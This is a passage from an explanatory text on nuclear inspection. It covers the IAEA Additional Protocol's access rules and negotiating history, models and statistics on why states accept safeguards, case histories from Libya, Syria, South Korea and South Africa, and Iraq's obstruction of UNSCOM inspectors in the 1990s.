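| Place | Reason for a visit | If the state cannot provide access |
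|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site; mines; other places with declared material | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, on a selective basis | No exception |
| Closed-down plants | To confirm that they are closed down | No exception |
| Research centres and equipment factories without nuclear material | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | "Every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way |
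| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or an inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | "Every reasonable effort" at neighbouring places or in another way |

The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a site for a routine inspection, they can visit any other building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. A government can move drums and papers in a day, but it would struggle to clean every particle out of a building, so the sampling partly makes up for the advance warning.

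Under Article 7, a state may ask for "managed access", which means arrangements that protect commercial secrets, maintain safety or keep information useful to bomb-makers from spreading. Staff might cover a control panel, for instance, or choose the route through a factory. The arrangements must still let inspectors provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on at the site.

Some of the changes are clerical but important. Inspectors used to wait a year or longer for a state's approval before making a first visit. Under the protocol, a state that does not object within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector. States must also issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Rockwood pointed out that it is hard to carry out a surprise inspection after asking the country's embassy for a visa.

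### What governments cut back

Rockwood says the final text looked remarkably like the first draft. That is fair for the overall design, but the record of the talks shows that negotiators cut back the access provisions considerably.

The secretariat's drafts listed where inspectors could go and, in most cases, let them visit without a specific reason. Japan, Brazil, Egypt and several others wanted to allow visits only to resolve a question or inconsistency. Australia, Sweden and Greece objected that Iraq had shown inspectors needed access to nuclear sites without prior suspicion. The American delegation was worried about undeclared sites and warned against "fighting the last war". The compromise, shown in the table, lets the agency visit nuclear sites without a particular suspicion but requires one elsewhere.

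The line falls there largely because of private property. Government regulators already oversaw nuclear sites but not ordinary engineering firms, and some governments doubted that their constitutions let them send foreign officials into such firms (American law on search warrants is one example). Early drafts would have allowed sampling practically anywhere in a country. The phrase "every reasonable effort" let governments accept the principle without promising something their courts might forbid. It also gives an evasive government an excuse, although that government must then satisfy the agency some other way.

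Article 4 forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Many governments felt that inspectors under the older agreements followed routines without asking whether the routines were useful, and did not want this extended to thousands of laboratories and workshops. The secretariat said it had no such plans. The rule probably weakens verification only a little, since most of the new information is descriptive and could not be audited the way a plutonium balance can.

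One draft stated that how intensively a country was checked would not necessarily depend on the size of its nuclear programme. Germany, Slovakia, Cuba and the Czech Republic wanted that line out, and the committee removed it. This smaller deletion seems more regrettable, because Iraq's declared programme had been small.

States also held back on trade. The secretariat had wanted to verify certain imports but dropped the idea before the committee met. Hooper and Rockwood would have liked exporters to report dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as some machine tools. Their consultations showed that governments would not agree to this, so the list covers only equipment made specially for nuclear work. Governments also insisted on stronger rules to keep their information confidential, and Rockwood believed there would have been no protocol without them.

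### A swipe sample in a workshop

This example is invented, but it follows the protocol's steps. A country has the protocol in force and has declared one enrichment plant, which makes fuel enriched to 4 per cent. A foreign supplier reports an odd order for vacuum pumps from a metal workshop in a provincial town, and satellite pictures show new power lines there. The country has not declared the workshop.

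The agency first asks the government to explain, and the government answers that the workshop repairs irrigation pumps. The agency is not convinced, so it requests access in writing, with its reasons and 24 hours' notice. It may skip asking for an explanation if the delay would let someone hide the evidence, though Rockwood expected that to be highly unusual.

Because the agency chose this place itself, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples, which they collect by wiping the machines, ventilation ducts and tops of door frames. The owner can cover a customer's design but cannot use managed access to prevent the sampling. If national law does not let the government force the owner to give access, the government has to try something else, such as letting inspectors sample next door.

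Laboratories search the dust on the cloths for uranium and count the atoms of each isotope. A grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across holds some 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium about 90 million of these would be uranium-235, compared with nearly 8 billion at 60 per cent enrichment, so a single grain can show that uranium has been enriched.

Suppose several uranium grains from a workshop test at 60 per cent enrichment, in a country that has never declared anything above 4 per cent. The result shows that highly enriched uranium, or something that had touched it, was in the workshop. It does not show how much there was, when it arrived or who made it. A single contaminated pump could have carried in all the grains.

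The government now says that the pumps were bought second-hand from a country with its own enrichment plants. Inspectors can test this by asking for the purchase papers, examining other pumps from the same shipment and, if the seller's government agrees, comparing the isotopes with samples from the seller's plant. Because the samples from the workshop left the question open, inspectors may also return there to look around and use radiation detectors.

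Article 10 requires the agency to tell the state within 60 days what it did, and to report the results on the disputed question within 30 days of establishing them. If the evidence supports the explanation about the pump, the matter may end with a corrected declaration. If the evidence contradicts it, the director general can take the case to the Board, which may make a non-compliance finding. If the state refuses further access, the agency could request a special inspection.

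Finding no uranium on the cloths would not have cleared the workshop either, because a factory that only makes centrifuge parts may never have had any uranium in it. A real case close to the invented one occurred in August 2003, when inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant in Iran, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). The origin of the particles became one of the main questions in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

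### Who has accepted the protocol

By 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force for 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In June 2026 the EU congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force, which makes at least 146 if no state has dropped out. Growth is now slow; Kerr and Nikitin counted 129 in October 2017. A state can also sign a protocol without bringing it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that the Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

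Most of the remaining states have little nuclear material, but some exceptions are important. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*, an inventory last updated in October 2024, lists eight states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate a protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. Brazil and Egypt refuse partly because they already consider the existing nonproliferation bargain unequal. Because the protocol is voluntary, it is weakest in the states that arouse the most suspicion. Whether a state joins still gives other governments some information, since joining is a fairly small burden for a state with nothing to hide.

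The five nuclear-weapon states have their own versions of the protocol. During the negotiation, the non-nuclear-weapon states made clear that they would not approve the model protocol unless the five announced what they would accept. Britain presented a joint text under which each of the five would choose its own measures, and the United States said it was the most all five could agree to. Australia wanted them at least to consult the agency before choosing, but China and Russia opposed this and the wording on consultation was removed.

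President Clinton promised that the United States would accept the whole protocol except for information or places of "direct national security significance". The American version took effect in January 2009. It follows the model closely, but the American government decides what the exclusion covers and when to use managed access. The exclusion does limited damage because the United States may legally own nuclear weapons, so it has no secret bomb programme for inspectors to find. The American protocol is useful because it gives the agency trade information and a place to practise its methods, and exposes American companies to some of the same nuisance as their foreign competitors.

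The British and French protocols apply to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China supply information about such activities but allow no physical access. India, which is outside the NPT, reports only on its nuclear exports.

### Could the IAEA have looked anyway?

Lawyers still disagree about what the IAEA may do in a state without the protocol. Rockwood holds that INFCIRC/153 already obliged the agency to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and that the protocol gave it better tools. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (Arms Control Law, 2014), written by a critic who debated her, disputes that the older agreements gave the agency authority to investigate whether undeclared material exists. It relies on the record compiled by Rosenthal and colleagues, who conclude that the protocol's existence suggests the agency previously lacked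 the powers it grants, "politically, if not also legally".

The disagreement is about whether a duty implies the powers needed to carry it out. In February 1995 the secretariat put both answers to the Board. Spain favoured reading the agreements in light of their purpose, to stop diversion to weapons. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. The secretariat advised caution, because each safeguards agreement is a contract with a state and the agency cannot reinterpret it alone. In March the Board decided that safeguards should be designed to give credible assurance that there were no undeclared activities. It did not settle which new measures already had a legal basis.

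The critic's argument about the tools is strong. If the agency could already have demanded lists of buildings and 24-hour visits, governments would hardly have spent a year negotiating them. His case is weaker on whether the agency may ask about undeclared material, because the committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 refused to limit inspection to reported material and provided for special inspections. The most natural reading is that the old agreements let the agency ask about undeclared material but gave it limited means of finding out. The agency's practice fits this reading, because it draws its stronger yearly conclusion only for states that also have the protocol.

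### Judging a state as a whole

Having more information changed how the agency plans inspections. Rockwood describes analysts comparing declarations, inspection results, satellite images, public sources and intelligence from governments to check whether a country's account is consistent. This grew into the state-level approach, in which the agency designs its checks for a country as a whole instead of applying the same list to every plant of a given type.

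IAEA staff begin by working out every plausible route to a first significant quantity of bomb material, and how long each would take. They call a route near-term if it needs two years or less, medium-term at two to five years and long-term at five or more. A country with an enrichment plant might produce the material within months by misusing it, so inspectors would check the plant more often. A country with only a power reactor would have to divert used fuel and build a secret reprocessing plant, which might take several years, so more of the effort might go into looking for signs of construction.

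Russia began objecting to this publicly in 2012. Its diplomats complained that the secretariat had developed the idea without proper approval from member states, and that judging a whole country would be subjective, could favour some governments over others and would give too much weight to intelligence from states with their own quarrels. They wanted inspections tied to objective criteria that every state could see. The director general replied with a report in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014, in which he promised that the approach would create no new obligations.

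The objection was reasonable, though partly self-interested, since Russia would like to limit the influence of Western intelligence services in Vienna and faces few inspections itself. A government that accepts inspectors wants to know that they will treat it like its neighbours, and it can check a formula more easily than an analyst's opinion. But a government can also easily plan around a formula, and under the formula-driven system, inspectors at Tuwaitha missed the buildings that mattered.

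The agency has since moved some way towards Russia's position. Between 2019 and 2024 it standardised the method, setting fixed processing times for a hypothetical secret plant and common detection targets, with help from experts from 13 countries, including Russia. By mid-2025 it had applied the new method to 45 states, all of which have the protocol and already receive the stronger conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. The agency is still adapting the method for states without the protocol. It has the least information about these states, and its judgement of any of them as a whole will be hardest to defend.

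## Why do states accept inspection, and does it keep them from building bombs?

Most governments that let in nuclear inspectors have never built a bomb. This is weaker evidence for inspection than it would be if inspectors had been assigned to countries at random. Governments decided for themselves whether to accept inspectors, and one that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by agreeing to checks. Whether inspection works therefore depends partly on why states accept it.

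### How much can a state afford to show?

Arms races are wasteful, since two rivals could often reach the same balance by agreement and keep the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom do this because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see things that would help their side in a war, such as the weak points of a base. In their view, fear of cheating isn't a sufficient explanation, because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

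In their model, one state may arm and another may watch it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state will keep a promise not to arm only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the first state can expect with the weapon, V is what it can expect after punishment, and δ (slightly below 1) discounts the future. On the left, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The term in brackets is the chance that the attempt to cheat is discovered and the reward is lost.

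In an invented example, the dispute is worth 10 in total. A fight now would destroy 1 and leave each side with 4.5, while a state that got the weapon could expect 9. With k = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.1 = 0.71. The left side reaches that figure only if τ is at least 0.74. If spies and satellites alone would catch 40 per cent of attempts, inspectors have to raise that to at least 74 per cent.

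A second condition is that what inspectors learn by accident must not improve their own government's prospects in a war too much. With these numbers, those prospects can rise from 4.5 to about 4.71. Beyond that, the deal fails because either the inspecting state would do better to attack or the inspected state would do better to refuse inspections. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.03 of the war prospects from the inspected state to the inspecting one, monitoring has to catch at least 76 per cent of attempts, and any higher level is also safe. If each 10 points shifts 0.1, monitoring has to catch 85 per cent but becomes too dangerous above 61 per cent, so no level of inspection works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

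Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspection, because nobody could hide one under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain resisted partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

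Officials who want to keep arming also have good reason to complain about spying, so such complaints are weak evidence of their real motives. The British papers are more convincing than most because the Admiralty wrote them privately for the cabinet, not for a foreign audience.

### Three inspections or seven?

By early 1963, the talks on banning nuclear tests had come down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three, and Washington was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors visiting a suspicious site could also look at whatever was nearby.

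Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that both were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year and the inspectors picked among them at random. They would catch a single secret test 4 per cent of the time with three visits and 10 per cent with seven. Against a series of ten tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 37 per cent with three visits and 68 per cent with seven. (Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better.) Seven visits were therefore worth having against a long series but nearly useless against a single test. Whether that was good enough depended on whether one test could change the military balance, which seismologists have no special knowledge of.

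Each side also felt it had already given ground. The Americans had come down from about twenty inspections. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had hinted that three would be enough, and he complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues on that basis.

The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could largely rely on its own instruments to detect them. It did not ban underground tests. Daley notes that the two governments also disagreed on inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the full ban.

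### Why nuclear fuel plants were easier to open

Given how the test-ban talks went, it is surprising that so many states accepted IAEA inspectors a few years later. Coe and Vaynman help explain why by comparing a ban on making nuclear material with a ban on turning it into a weapon. Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are large, slow and few in number, and civilian firms often run them, so an inspector who visits them learns little about a country's defences. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that can pass for ordinary explosives testing at a military base, so inspectors would need to enter many bases to check that it isn't happening.

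It also helps that the inspectors don't work for a rival government. A neutral agency that reports only whether a state has complied can in principle remove the danger altogether. But both sides must trust the agency to report what it finds, and to keep everything else from its members' intelligence services. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, and governments that dislike inspectors have cited this ever since.

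### What governments got in return

The oldest explanation is that states accept inspection to get nuclear technology. Because the NPT ties nuclear exports to safeguards, a country that wanted reactors had a commercial reason to sign. This fits countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and depended on foreign uranium. It fits less well the hundred or so members with almost no nuclear material, many of which never planned a reactor. Joining required little of them. The exchange can also encourage the spread of weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

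Alliance protection better explains the restraint of states that could have built a bomb. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea, and Park Chung Hee's government began a secret weapons programme. Washington then threatened the rest of the relationship. Seoul ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. But Britain and France built their own bombs while allied to the United States, and Sweden, which had no such ally, gave up a fairly advanced weapons effort and joined the treaty. Protection seems to have been important for some states on the front line of the Cold War but to explain rather little elsewhere.

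Other scholars emphasize American pressure. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that states join the treaty and its later additions largely because the United States persuades them to, and that it most easily persuades those already tied to the American-led order. One reviewer in a roundtable on the book, published by the scholarly network H-Diplo (2024), found her argument for America's central role compelling but thought she played down coercion, especially in 1995. Before members decided that year to make the treaty permanent, American diplomats approached other governments thousands of times and arranged flights and hotels for Pacific island delegates.

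In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of US sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside certain rules. Sanctions have a poor record of stopping programmes that are already running. Miller's explanation is that governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and never start, so only the more isolated ones are left to punish. This is plausible, and South Korea and Taiwan fit it, but there is little evidence to show why a state never started a programme. The threat also depended on American priorities. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then resumed it on a large scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

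The Soviet Union also wanted restraint. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared these challenges would make war more likely. For the Soviet Union, the obvious challenge was a West German bomb.

The last explanation is that inspection covers a state's neighbours too. In 1957, France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded Euratom, the European nuclear community, which had its own inspectors and formally owned its members' plutonium and enriched uranium. This looks like a small version of the 1946 plan, though plants stayed in national hands and France kept its military material out of Euratom's reach. French and Dutch officials could know what was happening in German plants because their own community was inspecting them. Later, the IAEA agreed to work alongside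 Euratom's inspectors.

Argentina and Brazil are the clearest case of mutual reassurance. Under military rule, each built an enrichment plant that no outsider inspected, and each rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Neither is known for certain to have decided to build a bomb, but each had to consider that the other might. After civilians returned to power, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney began nuclear cooperation in 1985 and then visited each other's secret plants. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test.

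In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A four-party agreement signed that December brought in the IAEA. Both countries accepted mutual inspection before they joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Brazil still limited what inspectors could see. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to hide the design, and the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors see the pipes and valves but not the machines.

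It is also hard to credit ABACC's inspectors with the outcome, because the presidents had already decided to end the rivalry when they invited them. Inspection probably made that decision easier to keep, which mattered particularly because the armed forces on both sides were unhappy about it.

### What the statistics can show

People often measure the NPT's success against old forecasts. In a 1963 memo, the US Defense Department predicted eight more nuclear-armed states, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni 2021). After India's 1974 test, the CIA thought ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to go nuclear, according to an essay republished by the history site Bunk. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is better than the forecasts, but only three fewer than the Defense Department predicted, and its memo already listed reasons for restraint, such as cost and lack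 of military need. We can't tell from the shortfall which of those reasons kept the number down.

A direct comparison of members with non-members is worse, because states that don't want a bomb are more likely to join. Suppose there are 180 countries, of which 160 have no interest in a bomb and all join. Of the other 20, ten join and ten stay out, and half of each group starts a weapons programme regardless of membership. Five of 170 members (3 per cent) then have programmes, against five of ten non-members (50 per cent). Membership appears very effective, although in this example it has no effect.

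*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the best-known attempt to deal with this. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their method. For each country in each year, they estimate how likely it was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then match members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. Among the matched pairs, the estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons is 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

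If an ordinary member had a 1.14 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, the roughly 190 members would together start about two a year, far more than happened. So those percentages must either count every year of a continuing programme or describe countries with unusual reasons to want a bomb. The ratio between the percentages, roughly six to one, is more useful.

CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question. Matching controls only for differences researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb tries to look like one that doesn't. A new leader may also regret that a predecessor signed the treaty but stay in because leaving would alarm other states. That country looks the same in the data as one that never wanted a weapon. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong a hidden factor would have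 to be to reverse their finding, and it would have to be quite large.

Other researchers are less sure that the treaty has any effect of its own. Of the 13 quantitative studies in a summary reproduced by CSIS, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The effect is hard to measure, partly because there are so few cases and governments hide when their programmes began and ended. Interpreting two or three histories differently can change a study's result.

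Kaplow (2022) argues in *Compliance*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, that each member of the treaty is willing to comply only as long as the others do. He argues that members use the treaty's recent record to judge whether others will comply, so the fewer violations there have been in recent years, the more likely a state is to comply. He supports this with data on members' weapons programmes and with Japan's internal debates about a bomb. In an earlier working paper, Kaplow (2014) expected the record to matter most to states whose own security depends heavily on whether others comply.

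In this theory, inspectors are useful even when they catch no one, because their yearly reports provide much of the information governments rely on. The statistical support is harder to interpret. No more than six members were seeking weapons at any one time, and violations became rarer after the Cold War, but many other things changed then too. According to one reviewer, Kaplow shows that the treaty slowed the spread of weapons, but also that members punished violators inconsistently and that the treaty helped some states acquire skills and plants they could later use to make a bomb.

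All of these studies measure the effect of NPT membership, which brings inspections but also export controls, a public promise and the threat of American sanctions. No study has separated the effect of inspections from the rest, and it is hard to see how one could, because nearly every non-nuclear-weapon state has accepted all of them together.

### Who found the secret programmes?

No country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. The claim is weakest for North Korea, which tested its first bomb after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. Several members did try to make weapons, and inspectors were not always the ones who noticed.

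Libya joined the NPT in 1975, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. Inspectors regularly visited its Soviet-built research centre at Tajura. During the 1980s, Libyan scientists there ran undeclared uranium experiments and separated a tiny amount of plutonium, and the inspectors missed both. From the 1990s Libya bought centrifuges, uranium gas and eventually a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. British and American intelligence services had penetrated that network. In October 2003, while already in secret talks with Muammar Gaddafi's government, they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. That December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme.

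The IAEA learned of most of this when the rest of the world did. Its inspectors then confirmed what Libya had bought and traced the network's suppliers, and in March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance. The inspectors had little chance of discovering the program earlier, because Libya's purchases were sitting in crates at undeclared sites and it hadn't yet enriched any uranium that might have left traces.

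The IAEA missed something much bigger in Syria, a member since 1969. With North Korean help, Syria built what the United States later identified as a plutonium-producing reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria said the destroyed building had been a military site unrelated to nuclear work.

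Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained undeclared particles of processed natural uranium. From these particles, the satellite images and the building's layout, the agency concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The Board voted 17 to 6, with many abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspectors did not take samples at the three related sites until 2024, and the agency reported in 2025 that one of them had uranium particles too. The agency could confirm the story, but slowly, and only after someone else had found the reactor and bombed it.

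South Korea offers better evidence that inspection works. In August 2004, as it made its first declarations under the Additional Protocol, it disclosed that scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier. They had made only 0.2 g, but it was enriched to an average of about 10 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. The government presumably disclosed this partly because it was about to let inspectors visit the institute at short notice and take swabs.

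Inspectors have also caught one important violation. In 1992, the agency's own laboratories found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false. They could do this because North Korea had declared the plant and some of the plutonium, which gave inspectors something to measure. In Iraq before 1991, and in Libya and Syria, the important work took place in places the countries' declarations would not have led inspectors to.

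### South Africa opens the books

South Africa was outside the NPT when it built its bombs, so inspectors had no chance to stop it. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments. But it went on to build six weapons, each with about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium.

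President F. W. de Klerk decided to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons soon after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government was negotiating an end to apartheid. Technicians took the weapons apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the designs and much of the paperwork. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement that September. It did not disclose the bombs publicly until March 1993.

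The inspectors had to establish that South Africa's first declaration was complete after more than a decade of secret production, a job for which the safeguards system had no routine. They used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declaration. The two figures didn't agree at first, largely because it was unclear how much uranium-235 had gone into the waste. After De Klerk's announcement the agency added weapons specialists to the team. They read the surviving records of the dismantling, interviewed staff, inspected the buildings where the bombs had been made and watched workers fill in the Kalahari test shafts.

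The agency found no sign that anything was missing, but it couldn't prove that nothing was, because of the measurement error in such a plant's accounts. It was confident largely because South Africa let inspectors go to places well beyond what its agreement required and produced people who could answer their questions. A government can easily grant that much access once it has given up the weapons it was hiding.

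### What inspectors can take credit for

No state under comprehensive safeguards is known to have taken a bomb's worth of material from a declared plant without inspectors noticing. Iraq planned to do so in 1990, but the Gulf War stopped it. States that wanted a weapon mostly built secret plants or bought what they needed on the black market, which costs more, takes longer and gives intelligence services more to find. Libya had tried for some two decades and still hadn't enriched any uranium by 2003. Part of that delay was due to incompetence, and Libya would have wanted to hide its work from American spies even if the IAEA had never existed. But a country with a large civilian nuclear industry, such as Japan or Germany, could build a bomb much faster using plants it already owns, and inspections do make that harder.

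Inspections also help governments keep promises they had already decided to make. A Brazilian president who wanted to end the rivalry with Argentina could more easily persuade his generals when Brazilian inspectors were visiting Argentine plants. If Kaplow is right, inspections have a similar but weaker effect on all the treaty's members, because each year in which the reports raise no alarm gives them less reason to reconsider.

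Most countries never wanted a bomb, more because of allies, cost, American pressure and the absence of a dangerous enemy than because of inspections. Spies, satellites and defectors have uncovered most secret programmes, and the inspectors' findings have come afterwards. Those findings still matter, because governments that distrust American or Israeli intelligence may believe the IAEA. In Syria's case, 17 members of the agency's Board accepted its conclusion, but this did not change what the Security Council did.

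## What happened when Iraq and North Korea resisted inspectors?

The Security Council did nothing about Syria, but twenty years earlier it had acted forcefully against Iraq. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Council passed Resolution 687, which made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km, and trade sanctions would continue until it did. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

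The inspectors could enter any place in Iraq without notice, take documents, fly their own aircraft and install cameras, and Iraq had no right to refuse. The Iraqi government said this infringed its sovereignty and signed the agreement in May 1991 only after the Council had hinted at more military action.

### Seven years of standoffs

Iraq obstructed the inspectors almost from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying electromagnets from the secret enrichment programme. In September an IAEA team found a large archive on the weapons effort, and Iraq refused to let it take the files away. According to the UN's log of the inspections, the team spent four days in the car park, until the Security Council threatened enforcement and Iraq gave way. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft and sent men into the demilitarised zone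 on the Kuwaiti border. American, British and French aircraft bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq let the flights resume.

Between the standoffs, the inspectors destroyed 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant (UNSCOM, 1998). The Project on Defense Alternatives also counts 16 destroyed buildings linked to nuclear weapons work. By the end of 1998 the IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues, although it still had questions about Iraq's past work.

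In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction, so it could not later show that it had disarmed. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, drew on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. He finds that Saddam expected a short inspection and meant to admit only what the inspectors already knew. In early 2003 Iraqi workers were still digging up pieces of bombs, built to carry biological agents, that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. These and earlier excavations accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors could not tell whether the other 29 were scrap or hidden weapons.

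In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq hurried to disclose everything he might reveal and steered inspectors to boxes of documents on his chicken farm. In 2004 the CIA concluded that large-scale concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, UNSCOM's inspectors had good reason to think it was continuing, because Iraq had hidden the full extent of its biological weapons programme through four years of inspections. They began to investigate the concealment, which led them to Saddam's palaces and the security services that protected him.

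Iraq responded by declaring some places "sensitive", and in June 1996 UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for entering them. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one of these sites filmed Iraqis moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river. Iraq then put eight "presidential sites" off limits. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and agreed on further procedures, and inspectors had visited all eight sites by early April.

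The improvement lasted four months. Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August and all monitoring on 31 October. UNSCOM told the Council a few days later that it could no longer give any assurance about Iraq's weapons. On 16 December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The Council's inspectors did not return for almost four years.

### What did Iraq gain by complying?

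In his chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly argues that Iraq resisted because Saddam came to think that punishment would continue whatever he did, even though he believed the threats and wanted relief. The usual explanation is that the sanctions were too loose or the threat of force too weak. Pauly calls the problem the assurance dilemma, because a threat works only if the target also expects to be spared when it complies.

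A simple formula shows the logic. Suppose S is the harm the sanctions do to the regime, d the chance that they continue if it defies the inspectors, r the chance that they continue if it complies, and C what compliance costs it. Then the regime should comply when

(d − r) × S > C.

In an invented example, punishment would do a regime 100 units of harm (S), and complying with inspectors would do it 10 (C). The chance of punishment is 95 per cent if it defies them (d) and 90 per cent if it complies (r). Complying therefore reduces the expected harm from punishment by only 5, so the regime refuses. If its opponents made punishment for defiance certain, the reduction would rise to 10, which only equals the harm of complying. If they instead cut the chance of punishment after compliance to 50 per cent, the reduction would be 45.

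American policy kept r high. France and Russia favoured lifting the sanctions in stages to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, went further and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official policy. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later said its strategy depended on a promise of sanctions relief that American leaders could not politically keep.

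Saddam's recorded remarks to his advisers support Pauly's account better than public statements could. In one meeting he described the choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The recordings are less useful for judging what he would have done after the sanctions ended. He accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, apparently hoping for immediate sanctions relief, but the United States doubted that he would keep accepting it once he regained his oil income.

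Sanctions also hurt Iraqis who had no say in their government's decisions. Before 1990 Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. By 1995 China, Russia and France were pressing for relief on humanitarian grounds, and the Council approved a scheme that let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine. Saddam refused it until November.

### Spying through the inspectors

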